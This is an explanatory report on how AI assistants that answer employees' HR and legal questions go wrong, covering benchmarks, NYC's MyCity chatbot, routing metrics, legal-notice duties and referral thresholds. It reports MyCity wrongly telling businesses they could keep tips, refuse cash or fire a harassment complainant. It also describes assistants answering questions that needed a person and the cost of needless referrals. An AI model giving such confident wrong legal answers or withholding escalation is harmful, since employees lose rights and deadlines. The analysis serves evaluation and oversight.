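| The search finds the wrong passage | An employee asks about holiday and parental leave, and the assistant answers from the entry on sick leave | The search settings and the entry's use case |
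| The model misreads the right passage | The entry allows a total cap of 24 months of fees, and the assistant accepts 24 months per claim | Clearer wording or a better model |
| The rule belongs to another country or contract type | An English employee gets the German deadline and loses her holiday a year earlier than she expects | The filter on country and contract type |
| Nobody asked for a decisive fact | The assistant approves a weekend job without asking whether the other employer is a competitor | The entry's required variables |
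| The answer presents unsettled law as settled | Courts disagree on whether a bonus counts towards holiday pay, and the assistant says that it does | A lawyer, who can add a referral trigger |
| A true answer omits a deadline or exception | A manager learns that she can end a supplier contract at renewal, but not that she must give notice 90 days before | The approved answer text |

Researchers often sort errors by what is visibly wrong with the answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) look at whether the model made an unsupported claim, reached the wrong conclusion, left out an essential condition or answered when it should have declined. This works well for comparing models, but a company also needs to know the cause of an error. A better model won't fix an outdated playbook entry, and correcting the entry won't help if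 the search keeps finding a different one.

A reviewer can use the log to trace the cause of a wrong answer. They first check the playbook entry against the law. If the entry is right, they check whether the assistant retrieved it, and then whether the answer follows from it. If both are true, the most likely cause is a missing fact. Routing errors, such as answering a dispute as a routine query, are a separate problem and can occur even when the text of the answer is accurate.

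Mondaq has published advice that in-house HR teams should ask an AI tool for its source and then read it. This catches some misreadings, but if the tool accurately quotes the English entry to someone in the German office, the reader won't notice the mistake unless they know that another entry exists.

### Error rates in legal research tools

An early Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that use retrieval made errors on about one in six queries. Later tests have found both lower and higher error rates.

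In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance. Each question asked whether a particular US state has a particular rule, for example whether unemployed people can keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from an annual comparison of state laws by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83%.

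Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, producing 596 false positives, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules in the answer key. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools.

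The researchers then checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes. In 135 cases STARA had found a rule that the attorneys had missed, and correcting the answer key raised its score to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so comparing 92% with their scores of 58% and 64% would be unfair. The correction probably wouldn't have helped Westlaw's tool much, though. On three questions that the researchers checked for every tool, only 5 of its 47 apparent false positives were correct.

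STARA's remaining errors were 69 missed rules, 44 misclassified rules and two citations of the wrong state's law. It missed some rules because a keyword filter screened out unusual wording, and others because they exist only in regulations, which STARA didn't search. Many of the 44 misclassifications involved expired rules. Michigan's code, for instance, still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. STARA quoted that date but still gave the formula as the state's method. The question hadn't specified whether expired rules should count.

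A yes/no test can't reveal every cause of wrong answers. This one didn't test whether a tool would leave out a deadline or fail to ask the user for a missing fact. It also can't measure how often a model presents unsettled law as settled, because an answer key needs questions on which the experts agree.

### Error rates in written answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested written answers from eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The 317 questions covered the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and Luxembourg's civil code. An answer counted as faulty if even one of its claims lacked support. The share of faulty answers ranged from 8.3% to 48.3% across the systems, and most faulty answers had only one unsupported claim.

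Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. On the GDPR questions, the GPT-5 system with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, of which 1.5% lacked support on average. If each claim fails independently with probability h, an answer with n claims contains at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

For h = 0.015 and n = 18, this is 24%, not far from the 20% that Das and colleagues measured. With five claims, it would be about 7%. This is a good reason to keep first-line answers short, but an answer that is too short will leave out the deadline or the exception.

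The rate also varied with the questions. The same GPT-5 system made unsupported claims in 8.3% of its answers about the civil code, but in 33.8% when a legal expert wrote 71 new questions about the same code. Another system, which paired GPT-4 with semantic search, made them in only 4.2% of its answers to the expert's GDPR questions. Das and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern held, with the GPT models doing better than the weakest open model. Even so, a company should be wary of any single percentage, including one from a vendor, unless it knows what the questions were.

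An unsupported claim may still be true. Das and colleagues also count claims that the evidence contradicts, but for several systems this count is higher than the count of unsupported claims, which should include the contradicted ones. It's therefore hard to tell how many answers were false.

Results also depend on the grader. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, answered questions about statutes. Two of the researchers compared its answers with the official ones and judged 28% wrong. An automatic grader rejected 38% of the same answers, partly because it rejected some that the researchers accepted as consistent with the facts but underspecified. The stricter standard may be better for employees, because an underspecified answer can omit a deadline.

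*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.61 for the best general models and 0.68 for a specialised model that the researchers trained themselves. These scores combine 12 kinds of task, so they don't mean that 39% and 32% of answers were wrong. They suggest that employment law isn't an especially easy subject for a language model.

None of these tests used a company playbook. The invented company's assistant searches 350 approved texts and filters them by country, which is easier than searching fifty state codes, so its error rate could well be lower. Even if only 5% of its 1,500 monthly direct answers were wrong, though, employees would receive 75 wrong answers a month.

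### What employees leave out

Benchmark questions usually come from people with legal training, who have organised the facts and removed irrelevant ones. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that such tests measure an upper bound on performance. Their concern is people who go to court without a lawyer and bury important facts in a long story, omit them, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Employees writing to a first-line assistant are in a similar position, though their questions are usually simpler.

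In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much people omit when they describe a dispute. They gave 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, two minutes to read about a real Chinese civil case. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the facts central to the dispute, and the others included 68.1% in messages almost as long. The group was small, and an employee may omit less because she knows her own situation better than a case she has just read. But she may also leave something out on purpose, such as an argument with her manager.

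Zhang and colleagues then tested what omissions do to a model's answers. They took 432 civil judgments and built two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer for each, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Ten models had to predict whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score was a quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

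κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as confusing either with "partly supported".

| Model | Complete facts | Facts missing | Facts missing, model may ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.623 | 0.428 | 0.479 |

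Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both lost about a third of their score when facts were missing. Asking up to three rounds of questions recovered 40% of that loss for Claude Opus 5 and 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These conditions were generous, because the "client" was another model that had been given the relevant facts and told to answer cooperatively.

The model's score depended heavily on what it asked. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after questions that brought out the missing facts, but only 0.386 after questions that didn't, which was lower than when it asked nothing. The models were also worst at asking useful questions when the dispute was about an amount of money. A playbook entry's required variables can help here, because the model doesn't have to work out what to ask.

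In a pilot, three models without an instruction to ask questions flagged that essential facts were missing in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases, and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%. Routine HR questions would probably show a drop too, but not one of the same size, because court verdicts are much harder to predict than a holiday balance and the researchers deliberately removed the facts that mattered most.

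Real messages can contain even fewer facts. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 queries sent to a legal-help tool based on GPT-4, and 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. Many of these people may have wanted only general information, since just 129 queries called for fully personal advice on what to do. An in-house assistant can fill some gaps from the HR record, but the record won't show that the weekend job is with a competitor.

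Employees also build mistaken beliefs into their questions. An employee who asks "How much of my bonus do I have to pay back if I resign?" assumes that they have to pay something back. Das and colleagues tested questions of this kind, including one about how companies should submit their assessments to a public registry that the GDPR doesn't require. On 26 such questions about the GDPR, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers contained an unsupported claim, depending on the system.

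The evidence on lay wording is weaker. Das and colleagues labelled their questions by type of user. On the civil code, a small open model, Llama 3, with keyword search had a fault rate of 26% for experts' questions and 80% for citizens'. With GPT-5 and the same search method, the rates were 12% and 3%. Their "citizen" questions are short, factual and correctly worded, which real ones often aren't. Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions. Three small, older models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin present this only as a demonstration, and they misspelled every fourth word, which few employees would do.

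In the invented company, the most likely mistake seems to be using an ordinary term that has a different legal meaning, such as "parental leave" for maternity leave. None of these experiments tested this mistake. Such a message contains no misspelling or other sign that anything is wrong.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave the public direct answers about employment rules, illustrates several of these errors. The city launched it in October 2023 to help small businesses with local regulations. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI and used information from the city's Department of Small Business Services.

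Journalists from the news organisations The Markup and The City put questions to New York City's AI chatbot for businesses and compared its replies with the law. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that the chatbot wrongly said employers could take their workers' tips and that no regulations covered telling staff about schedule changes. It also said a restaurant could refuse cash, which city law forbids, and made similar errors in other languages.

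Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* gives the reasoning behind one version of the tips answer. The chatbot correctly described an employer's duty to report tips and cited genuine city guidance, but misread it to mean that the employer could keep a share. In its reply about cash, the chatbot wrongly said that no such regulation existed. It may have failed to find the law and taken that to mean there was none.

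Mayor Eric Adams defended the city's decision to keep the chatbot online while admitting that some answers were wrong, according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Readers then tried their own questions, and The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour days after the first story. Adams claimed that improvements would make it the best chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*.

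New York City's chatbot stayed in use for almost two years after the first investigation. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that his spokesperson had confirmed the plan to remove it, and VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* reported that it had been discontinued.

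The published examples can't give us an error rate, because the journalists chose which questions to ask and which replies to report. The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information.

### How often people get it wrong

A wrong answer from the assistant matters less if the HR desk would have made the same mistake. Afane and colleagues obtained a human error rate almost by accident when they found the 135 rules that the Department of Labor's attorneys had missed. Those omissions amount to 8% of the 1,647 answers, about the same as STARA's error rate after the correction.

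The attorneys' real error rate may be higher, because the researchers checked only the answers on which STARA and the attorneys disagreed and would have missed any mistake both made. Some of the omissions are debatable. The researchers counted Minnesota as having a self-employment programme because it runs one that they consider functionally equivalent, but the attorneys may have applied a stricter definition. The work also differed from first-line advice, because a team spent more than six months compiling a 200-page comparison of state laws, whereas an HR specialist answers one person's question, often within minutes and usually about rules she knows well.

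An audit of a telephone advice line, such as one run by a tax authority or an advice charity, would be a closer comparison, because the callers are laypeople who may act on what they hear. Neither Afane and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compare their systems with such a line. Even an accurate audit would apply only partly to a company. Auditors who call with a prepared script supply clean facts, so their result is an upper bound, like a benchmark score. A public line also explains public rules, while an HR desk has to apply the company's own contracts and policies. A telephone adviser can also hear a caller hesitate and ask why.

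A company can make a better comparison by giving its HR desk and its AI assistant the same few hundred real questions, worded as employees wrote them, and having a lawyer mark both sets of answers without knowing which is which.

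## What is wrong routing, and what harm does it do?

Wrong routing is any error about who should handle a question. A lawyer who reviews the assistant's answers could find them all accurate and still miss a serious fault, because some of the questions should have gone to a person. There are three kinds of wrong routing.

A missed referral is a question the assistant answers itself when it should have sent it to a person. If a salesperson in the invented company asks about a liability cap of 36 months of fees and the assistant proposes 24 as a compromise, nobody with authority has looked at the request. A needless referral is a question the assistant sends to a person when it could safely have answered it. For example, an English employee asks how much notice she has to give, and the assistant sends her to HR even though a playbook entry answers her question. A misdirected referral is a question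 the assistant sends to the wrong person, such as a German employee's holiday dispute that goes to the HR team in England.

### One month of routing

Suppose lawyers and HR specialists read all 2,000 of the invented company's questions from one month and decide that 450 needed a person. The assistant referred 500 questions, but only 380 of those needed one.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
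|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 380 | 120 | 500 |
| Answered directly | 70 | 1,430 | 1,500 |
| Total | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |

The company can calculate three measures from this table:

containment rate = 1,500 / 2,000 = 75%

routing accuracy = (380 + 1,430) / 2,000 = 90.5%

share of necessary referrals missed = 70 / 450 = 15.6%

So roughly one in six questions that needed a person never reached one. The containment rate doesn't show this because it depends only on how many questions the assistant referred. If the assistant had referred 500 questions at random, the rate would still be 75%, but the assistant would have missed about three quarters of the 450 questions that needed a person.

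Routing accuracy depends mostly on the questions that don't need a person, because they are the majority. An assistant that never referred anything would score 77.5%. Accuracy can also rise while the assistant misses more of the questions that do need a person. Suppose the company changes a setting so that the assistant answers 50 questions it used to refer, of which 30 didn't need a person and 20 did. Accuracy rises because the assistant now routes 30 more questions correctly, but it also misses 20 more that needed a person.

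| | Current setting | After the change | No referrals at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 75% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Routing accuracy | 90.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
| Necessary referrals missed | 15.6% | 20% | 100% |

After the change, both of the favourable figures go up, but 90 people a month instead of 70 fail to reach the specialist they need. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed referral does than a needless one. If it does w times as much, the total harm is 70w + 120 before the change and 90w + 90 after it, so the change makes things worse if w is more than 1.5. A needless referral usually takes up a few minutes of a specialist's time, while a missed one can mean an employee loses her leave, so w is probably much higher than 1.5.

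A very high containment rate may therefore be a bad sign. If the invented company matched IBM's 94%, its assistant would refer only 120 questions a month, so it would miss at least 330 of the 450 that needed a person. Fewer of IBM's common questions may need a person, but we can't confirm that from the rate alone.

The table also counts a misdirected referral as a success. If 40 of the 380 necessary referrals went to the wrong person, only 340 of the 450 questions, just over three quarters, reached the right one. The log doesn't mark the 70 missed referrals, so the company has to estimate their number by having people read a sample of the direct answers.

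### Questions that also give legal notice

The most harmful missed referrals probably happen when an employee asks about one thing and, in passing, tells the company something that triggers a legal duty.

Suppose an employee in the Californian office writes on Monday 2 November 2026: "I'm pregnant and will be off from March to May. Does my vacation keep building up?" The playbook can answer the vacation question, but the message may well also be notice under the Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), the US federal law that lets eligible employees take unpaid leave and return to their job. The regulations, set out in *Employee and Employer Rights and Obligations Under the Act* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal rules, don't require an employee asking for such leave for the first time to mention the Act. She has to give the expected timing and length of the leave and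 enough information for the employer to realise that it may qualify. The regulations list pregnancy as an example of such information. Calling in "sick" without saying more is not enough.

The employer then has five business days, until Monday 9 November, to tell her whether she is eligible, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It must also give her a written explanation of her rights and obligations. Once it knows enough to decide whether the leave qualifies, it has five business days to tell her whether the leave will count as FMLA leave. An employer that fails to give these notices may have to pay for lost wages and benefits or reinstate the employee.

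The eCFR text gives an example of how such a failure can hurt someone. An employee takes leave to care for a seriously ill child, believing it won't count towards the annual entitlement, and plans to save that entitlement for a spouse's surgery. If the employer had told the employee in time that the leave counted, the employee might have found someone else to look after the child.

A request for changes at work because of a disability can be just as informal. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), sets out the rule in its *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002). An employee only has to tell the employer that they need a change at work for a medical reason. They can use plain English and any mode of communication. One of the agency's examples is "I need six weeks off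 to get treatment for a back problem." Asking for a new chair because the old one is uncomfortable doesn't count, since the employee hasn't linked the request to a medical condition.

When an employee asks for a change at work because of a disability, the employer should discuss what they need and may be liable if it doesn't. It can ask the employee to fill in a form but can't ignore the first request. The guidance is old, and a law that took effect in 2009 widened the definition of disability, so more employees are now entitled to such changes.

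Referral triggers based on legal vocabulary will miss many of these requests. According to JD Supra's *ChatGPT, Esquire*, an employee who asks ChatGPT to draft an accommodation request gets a template containing terms such as "ADA" and "reasonable workplace accommodations". A keyword trigger would catch that letter but miss an employee who asks whether she can start at ten because her treatment is in the mornings. Her question is also an accommodation request under the EEOC guidance.

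Employees may also report wrongdoing by asking a question. Someone in the German office might write, "My manager wants me to sign a safety certificate for a batch nobody has tested. Do I have to?" A playbook entry could truthfully answer no. But *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, defines a report as any spoken or written communication of information about a breach. Reasonable suspicion is enough, and the directive covers product safety.

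The directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have a secure internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If they never acknowledge it, the three months begin when the seven days end. If the German employee's message of 2 November counts as a report and nobody notices it, feedback is still due by 9 February 2027. The directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, so the company's German lawyer has to confirm the details.

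Harassment complaints are harder to recognise. An employee who asks "Does the harassment policy cover the Christmas party?" may be organising the party or may have been groped by a colleague at the last one. BenefitsPRO's *Chatbots can raise unique labor and employment law risks* (2023) says that employees may use an HR chatbot to report discrimination, harassment or retaliation, and that a timely response matters. Canadian HR Reporter's *What should employers be considering when it comes to AI* adds that a chatbot may overlook a report made in slang, GIFs or emojis, even though employers must investigate workplace harassment under Canadian safety statutes. The assistant can't tell from the party question alone why the employee is asking, but it can answer yes, name someone the employee can talk to in confidence, and refer the matter if the employee says that something happened.

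A manager's question can also reveal a complaint. *NYC AI Chatbot Gives Faulty Legal Advice, Prompting Review* (Smith, 2024) reported that New York City's chatbot wrongly suggested that an employer may fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment. If a manager asks a first-line assistant whether he can do that, the assistant should refer the question as well as correctly answering "no", because someone has probably complained and may be about to lose their job.

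Neither the US rules nor the directive applies to the English office. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, an employer's duty to make adjustments depends partly on whether it knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, about the disability, so a message in the company's own assistant could matter a great deal. The UK also has separate rules on maternity leave and whistleblowing, so an English lawyer has to set the triggers for that office.

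### Does telling the assistant count as telling the company?

The law here appears to be untested. The American and European rules mention supervisors, phone calls, letters and voicemail, but not a chatbot that answers by itself.

There are good arguments that such a message counts. The EEOC accepts any mode of communication. The deadline for an FMLA eligibility notice runs from the employee's request or when the employer learns that leave may qualify. A company that invites employees to bring their leave questions to an assistant, and stores every message, will struggle to argue that it didn't know. The American employment law firm Ogletree Deakins raises the possibility that an employee who mentions a health condition to a chatbot has given the employer sufficient notice. The log would also show the date of the message, and Fisher Phillips' *Biggest mistakes businesses make when deploying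 AI chatbots* warns that chat histories can become evidence in court.

However, the FMLA regulations allow an employer to require employees to contact a specific person about leave. If an employee doesn't follow that rule and no unusual circumstances excuse her, the employer may delay or deny the leave. The directive defines a report broadly, but it protects people who report internally only if they follow its rules on internal channels, and the company may never have set up its HR assistant as such a channel. The same message could therefore count as notice under one law but not another.

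A line on the screen saying employees can't give notice through the assistant might help the company in a dispute about leave. It would probably help less with a disability request, which the employer can't ignore wherever it arrives. The company's argument gets weaker still if it officially uses the assistant to receive complaints, which some companies are considering, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Protecting companies that use chatbots for certain HR functions*.

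Until courts settle the question, it is safer for the company to treat such a message as notice from the moment the employee sends it, because if that turns out to be wrong, the company has only replied sooner than it had to.

The assistant shouldn't settle the matter by questioning the employee about her health. BenefitsPRO notes that the ADA restricts disability-related questions, and that a chatbot may infringe the employee's rights by asking something likely to draw out information about a health condition. The FMLA regulations do expect employers to ask for more information when they need it, and the EEOC allows relevant questions after a request, but a trained person should decide what to ask.

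### When a correct answer is a routing failure

The German employee's question about untaken holiday seemed ideal for a direct answer, and the assistant correctly answered 22.5 days. But the employee's message began "I start parental leave in October", and the assistant didn't check whether the company already knew about the leave.

If the HR system shows approved leave from 1 October, the direct answer is fine. If it shows nothing, this message may be the first the company has heard of the leave. The employee gets a correct figure and may reasonably think she has told her employer. Nobody arranges cover for her work. If the company requires a separate request by a certain date, she may miss the deadline. A reviewer who compares the answer with the playbook entry will mark it correct.

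A scope check can prevent this by establishing first whether the assistant should handle the matter alone. Anthropic's employment plugin has a strict one in *worker-classification*, a file that helps decide whether a new worker should be an employee, an independent contractor, an agency temp or a vendor's employee. Before collecting any details, the model must ask whether the work has already started. If it has, even a few days ago, the model must stop and recommend referral, typically to the company's general counsel and an outside employment lawyer.

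The timing affects what is at stake. A manager who learns before the work starts that a "contractor" is really an employee can change the contract. If the manager learns this two years later, the company may owe back pay, payroll taxes and penalties, and it needs to plan how to put things right as well as classify the worker.

Users can override the stop by typing "proceed anyway", but a hesitant "I guess" isn't enough. Every later output then carries a warning that the analysis doesn't cover the existing liability. The override may suit a lawyer who is planning ahead, but the company should remove it from a first-line assistant, because a manager in a hurry will probably use it.

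One of the file's own sample requests shows how easy it is to miss the decisive fact. The user asks whether an arrangement with a recruiter is acceptable and mentions that the recruiter "works exclusively" for the company. The present tense suggests that she has already started, so the check should stop this request, but the file lists it as an ordinary example of use.

For parental leave, the equivalent check is whether the leave is already in the HR system, which software can look up without asking the employee. If it isn't, the assistant can still answer the holiday question, but it should also pass the message to the leave specialist and tell the employee it has done so.

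### Referrals to the wrong person

An assistant can recognise that a question needs a person and still send it to the wrong one. The most dangerous recipient is the manager the employee is complaining about. Copying in the line manager is harmless when someone requests a laptop, but if the ticket system copies him in on the safety certificate question, he will learn who reported him. The directive forbids disclosing a reporting person's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without that person's explicit consent, with narrow exceptions for investigations and court proceedings.

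The assistant's log can cause the same breach, because HR staff or the vendor's engineers may be able to read the employee's message there. The company therefore needs to move such messages to restricted storage, even if the referral went to the right person.

Some questions that need a lawyer go to HR instead. If a manager asks about extending a contractor of two years, an HR specialist may reply by email that the contractor has really been an employee all along. Under the *worker-classification* file, a lawyer should lead that analysis so that it is privileged, meaning that the company can normally keep it from the other side in a lawsuit. The specialist's email may not have that protection, and the company can't count on it for the manager's conversation with the assistant either. Fisher Phillips reports that two recent US federal cases reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether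 employees' exchanges with AI tools are protected.

A referral to the wrong country's team sends the question to someone who knows different rules. WeMoral's *2026 Report on Whistleblower Directive Transposition Across the EU* (2026), a vendor's comparison of all 27 member states, finds that workers who report the same wrongdoing in Madrid, Tallinn and Budapest come under three materially different laws. It lists a maximum fine of €1 million in Spain for companies that don't comply, and none in six member states.

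Spain is also stricter than the directive about misaddressed reports. The directive's forwarding rule covers only public authorities. The Spanish law, published in the country's official gazette (BOE, 2023), says a company's procedure must require anyone who receives a misaddressed report to forward it immediately to the manager of the reporting system. The report must stay confidential in the meantime, and the company must train its staff in these duties. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has such a rule for its own staff. Its *Procedimiento gestión de informaciones* directs relevant reports to the authority's internal channel, however they arrive. If the invented company opened a Spanish office and its assistant sent a report from there to the HR team in England, the delay alone could put the company in breach.

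Finally, the assistant may refer a question to a queue that nobody reads, perhaps because the specialist has left or the team has changed its name. Under the FMLA regulations, if company policy tells employees to call a certain number but nobody answers and the voicemail is full, those unusual circumstances can excuse an employee from following the policy. An unread chat queue seems hard to distinguish from a full voicemail box, yet in the invented company's table, every question in that queue counts as a correct referral.

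### What needless referrals cost

A company could avoid every missed referral by referring everything, but it would then have no first line. In the invented company, if each of the present 120 needless referrals a month takes a specialist 20 minutes, together they take 40 hours, or about one person's working week. They also make up 24% of the queue, so a pregnant employee's message with a five-day deadline may wait behind questions about notice periods. Lewis Silkin lists complaints and requests for personal data among the work that AI is adding for legal teams, and needless referrals take up the same lawyers' time.

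Sending a routine question to a lawyer delays the employee who asked it. If she needs to know today whether she can show a supplier the company's plans, she may not wait two days for a lawyer to confirm that the standard non-disclosure agreement is enough. She may ask a public chatbot instead, and if her message also mentions a pregnancy or an untested batch, the company won't receive it.

A lawsuit by Nippon Life Insurance Company shows what employers and insurers fear from public chatbots. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots, counsel and caution*, the company alleges that ChatGPT gave an employee unlicensed legal advice and induced her to breach a settlement and try to revive a dispute over disability benefits. These are allegations in a case that has only just begun, and they concern a settled dispute, not a routine question. They also don't show how many employees turn to a public chatbot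 because their company's assistant wouldn't answer.

Needless referrals are much easier to notice than missed ones. Specialists see needless referrals every day and can complain about them, but an employee who gets a quick, plausible answer usually doesn't know that a person should have read the question. Complaints will so push the company towards fewer referrals, as in the setting change that raised both containment and accuracy. Before approving such a change, the company should find out how many of the questions it would stop referring needed a person.

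## How well can an assistant tell when to hand a question over?

Each month the invented company's assistant answers 70 questions that should have gone to a person. To catch more of them, it has to identify them from the message and the HR record alone, because nobody has read the question yet. A company can base the decision to hand a question over on fixed triggers, a separate classifier, or the model's estimate of its own certainty, and each method misses a different kind of question.

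### Triggers, classifiers and certainty

Fixed triggers are the easiest to trust. For example, software can check whether a contract ends during an employee's leave. The check gives the same result every time, and a lawyer can read the rule without knowing anything about AI. But keyword triggers miss requests made in everyday words, such as a request to start work at ten, and no trigger covers a circumstance nobody anticipated.

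A classifier, also called a router, is a separate model that reads the message and assigns it to a category before the main model writes anything. Because it learns from examples, it can recognise a request that uses none of the expected words. It will probably do worst on rare messages, because it has few examples of them, and many of the messages that are harmful to miss are rare.

The third basis for handing a question over is the model's certainty. A developer can prompt the model to rate its certainty, read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or run the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. These methods fail when the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty. When a playbook entry is out of date, for example, the text is still clear and contains nothing to lower the model's certainty. The methods also measure certainty about the answer,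 not about who should handle the question. A model could give the German employee's 22.5 days with high certainty and still fail to flag that the company may not have known about her leave.

### A working router at Meta

In *Compliance Brain Assistant*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a router that their employer, Meta, uses in an assistant for staff who handle compliance tasks. The assistant has two paths, and the router chooses between them. FastTrack answers general questions after at most one search of the company's documents. FullAgentic works in several steps, looking up internal records and calling other tools.

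A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, chooses the path. It is instructed to pick FullAgentic for any question that needs information about a particular internal record. The instructions include ten real queries as examples, which the team labelled by running them through FullAgentic and noting whether it used a tool.

The router chose the right path for 13 of 15 test questions that experts had labelled. With so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere between about 60% and 98%. A model almost nine times larger got the same 13 right, so the router's size doesn't seem to limit its accuracy.

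In the company's own test, the router improved the answers. On 50 questions about compliance concepts, an automatic grader passed 82% of the answers with the router, 76% when every question went to FastTrack, and 42% when every question went to FullAgentic. The router's lead over FastTrack was only three questions. On 54 questions about particular records, the answers contained on average 67.5% of the expected keywords with the router, 69.7% with FullAgentic alone and 9.8% with FastTrack alone.

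Both paths end in an automated answer, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe referring any question to a person. The router sorts questions by the information they need, not by the harm a wrong answer would do, so a general question about dismissal would take the fast path. A first-line assistant can use the same design, but it needs different categories and a much larger test.

### When is a referral worth its cost?

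Suppose a referral costs R, a wrong answer costs E, and the assistant's answer has a probability p of being wrong. Answering directly then costs p × E on average, and referring costs R. The company should refer the question when

p × E > R, or p > R / E

The engineer C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970, for pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

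In the invented company, a referral takes 20 minutes of a specialist's time, which costs £30 at £90 an hour. If a wrong answer about an ordinary matter costs £1,500, the assistant should refer any such question when it is more than 2% likely to be wrong (30 / 1,500). A wrong answer about a dismissal might cost £30,000, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%.

This assumes that the specialist never makes a mistake. If specialists give a wrong answer with probability h, a referral costs R + h × E, and the rule becomes

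p > R / E + h

With h = 0.5%, the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5% for the ordinary question and from 0.1% to 0.6% for the dismissal question. The specialist's time on a dismissal question costs £30, but a 0.5% risk of a £30,000 mistake has an expected cost of £150. When mistakes are expensive, the specialist's accuracy therefore matters much more than what the specialist charges. The 0.5% should be the specialist's error rate on the questions the assistant actually refers, which are probably harder than average.

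These costs are all hard to find out. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, weighs wrong legal citations against needless reviews, but knows of no measured ratio between their costs and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. The invented company's ratios are 50 for ordinary questions and 1,000 for dismissals, which are also guesses. If the company can only say that a wrong answer costs between £500 and £5,000, its threshold could be anywhere from 6% down to 0.6%.

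The costs behind an average can also be very uneven. An average of £1,500 might mean that 19 wrong answers in 20 do no harm and the twentieth costs £30,000. A company could go a year without seeing that twentieth case and conclude that errors are cheap. The threshold also depends on whose costs the company counts. When the English employee loses 15 days of holiday because of a wrong date, she bears the loss and her employer gets 15 days of work. A company that enters only its own losses in the formula will set the threshold too high for her.

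A referral takes 20 minutes of the specialist's time. It also makes the employee wait, and they may ask a public chatbot in the meantime. Including the wait and that risk in R raises the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from past questions

The rule also needs a value for p. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results, so that answers it rates as 2% likely to be wrong are wrong 2% of the time. Many models aren't calibrated, but a company can still use their scores to rank answers by certainty, then use past questions to decide how uncertain an answer must be before the question is handed over.

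Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a way to decide when to hand a question over, with a guaranteed maximum error rate. The company runs the assistant on past questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and records its uncertainty score. It then tries several thresholds and counts the errors among the responses that score below each one, which are those the assistant would be allowed to give.

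A low observed error rate may be luck, so for each threshold the company calculates an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the number of errors it counted. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose upper bound stays within the limit it has set.

The invented company has 1,000 past questions, a 2% limit and three candidate thresholds, and it accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails.

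| Threshold | Answered directly | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Middle | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Loose | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The company would choose the middle threshold. The loose one has an observed error rate of exactly 2%, but its true rate could easily be 3%. The strict one has the fewest errors, but the upper bound on its error rate is higher than the middle one's because it is calculated from fewer answers.

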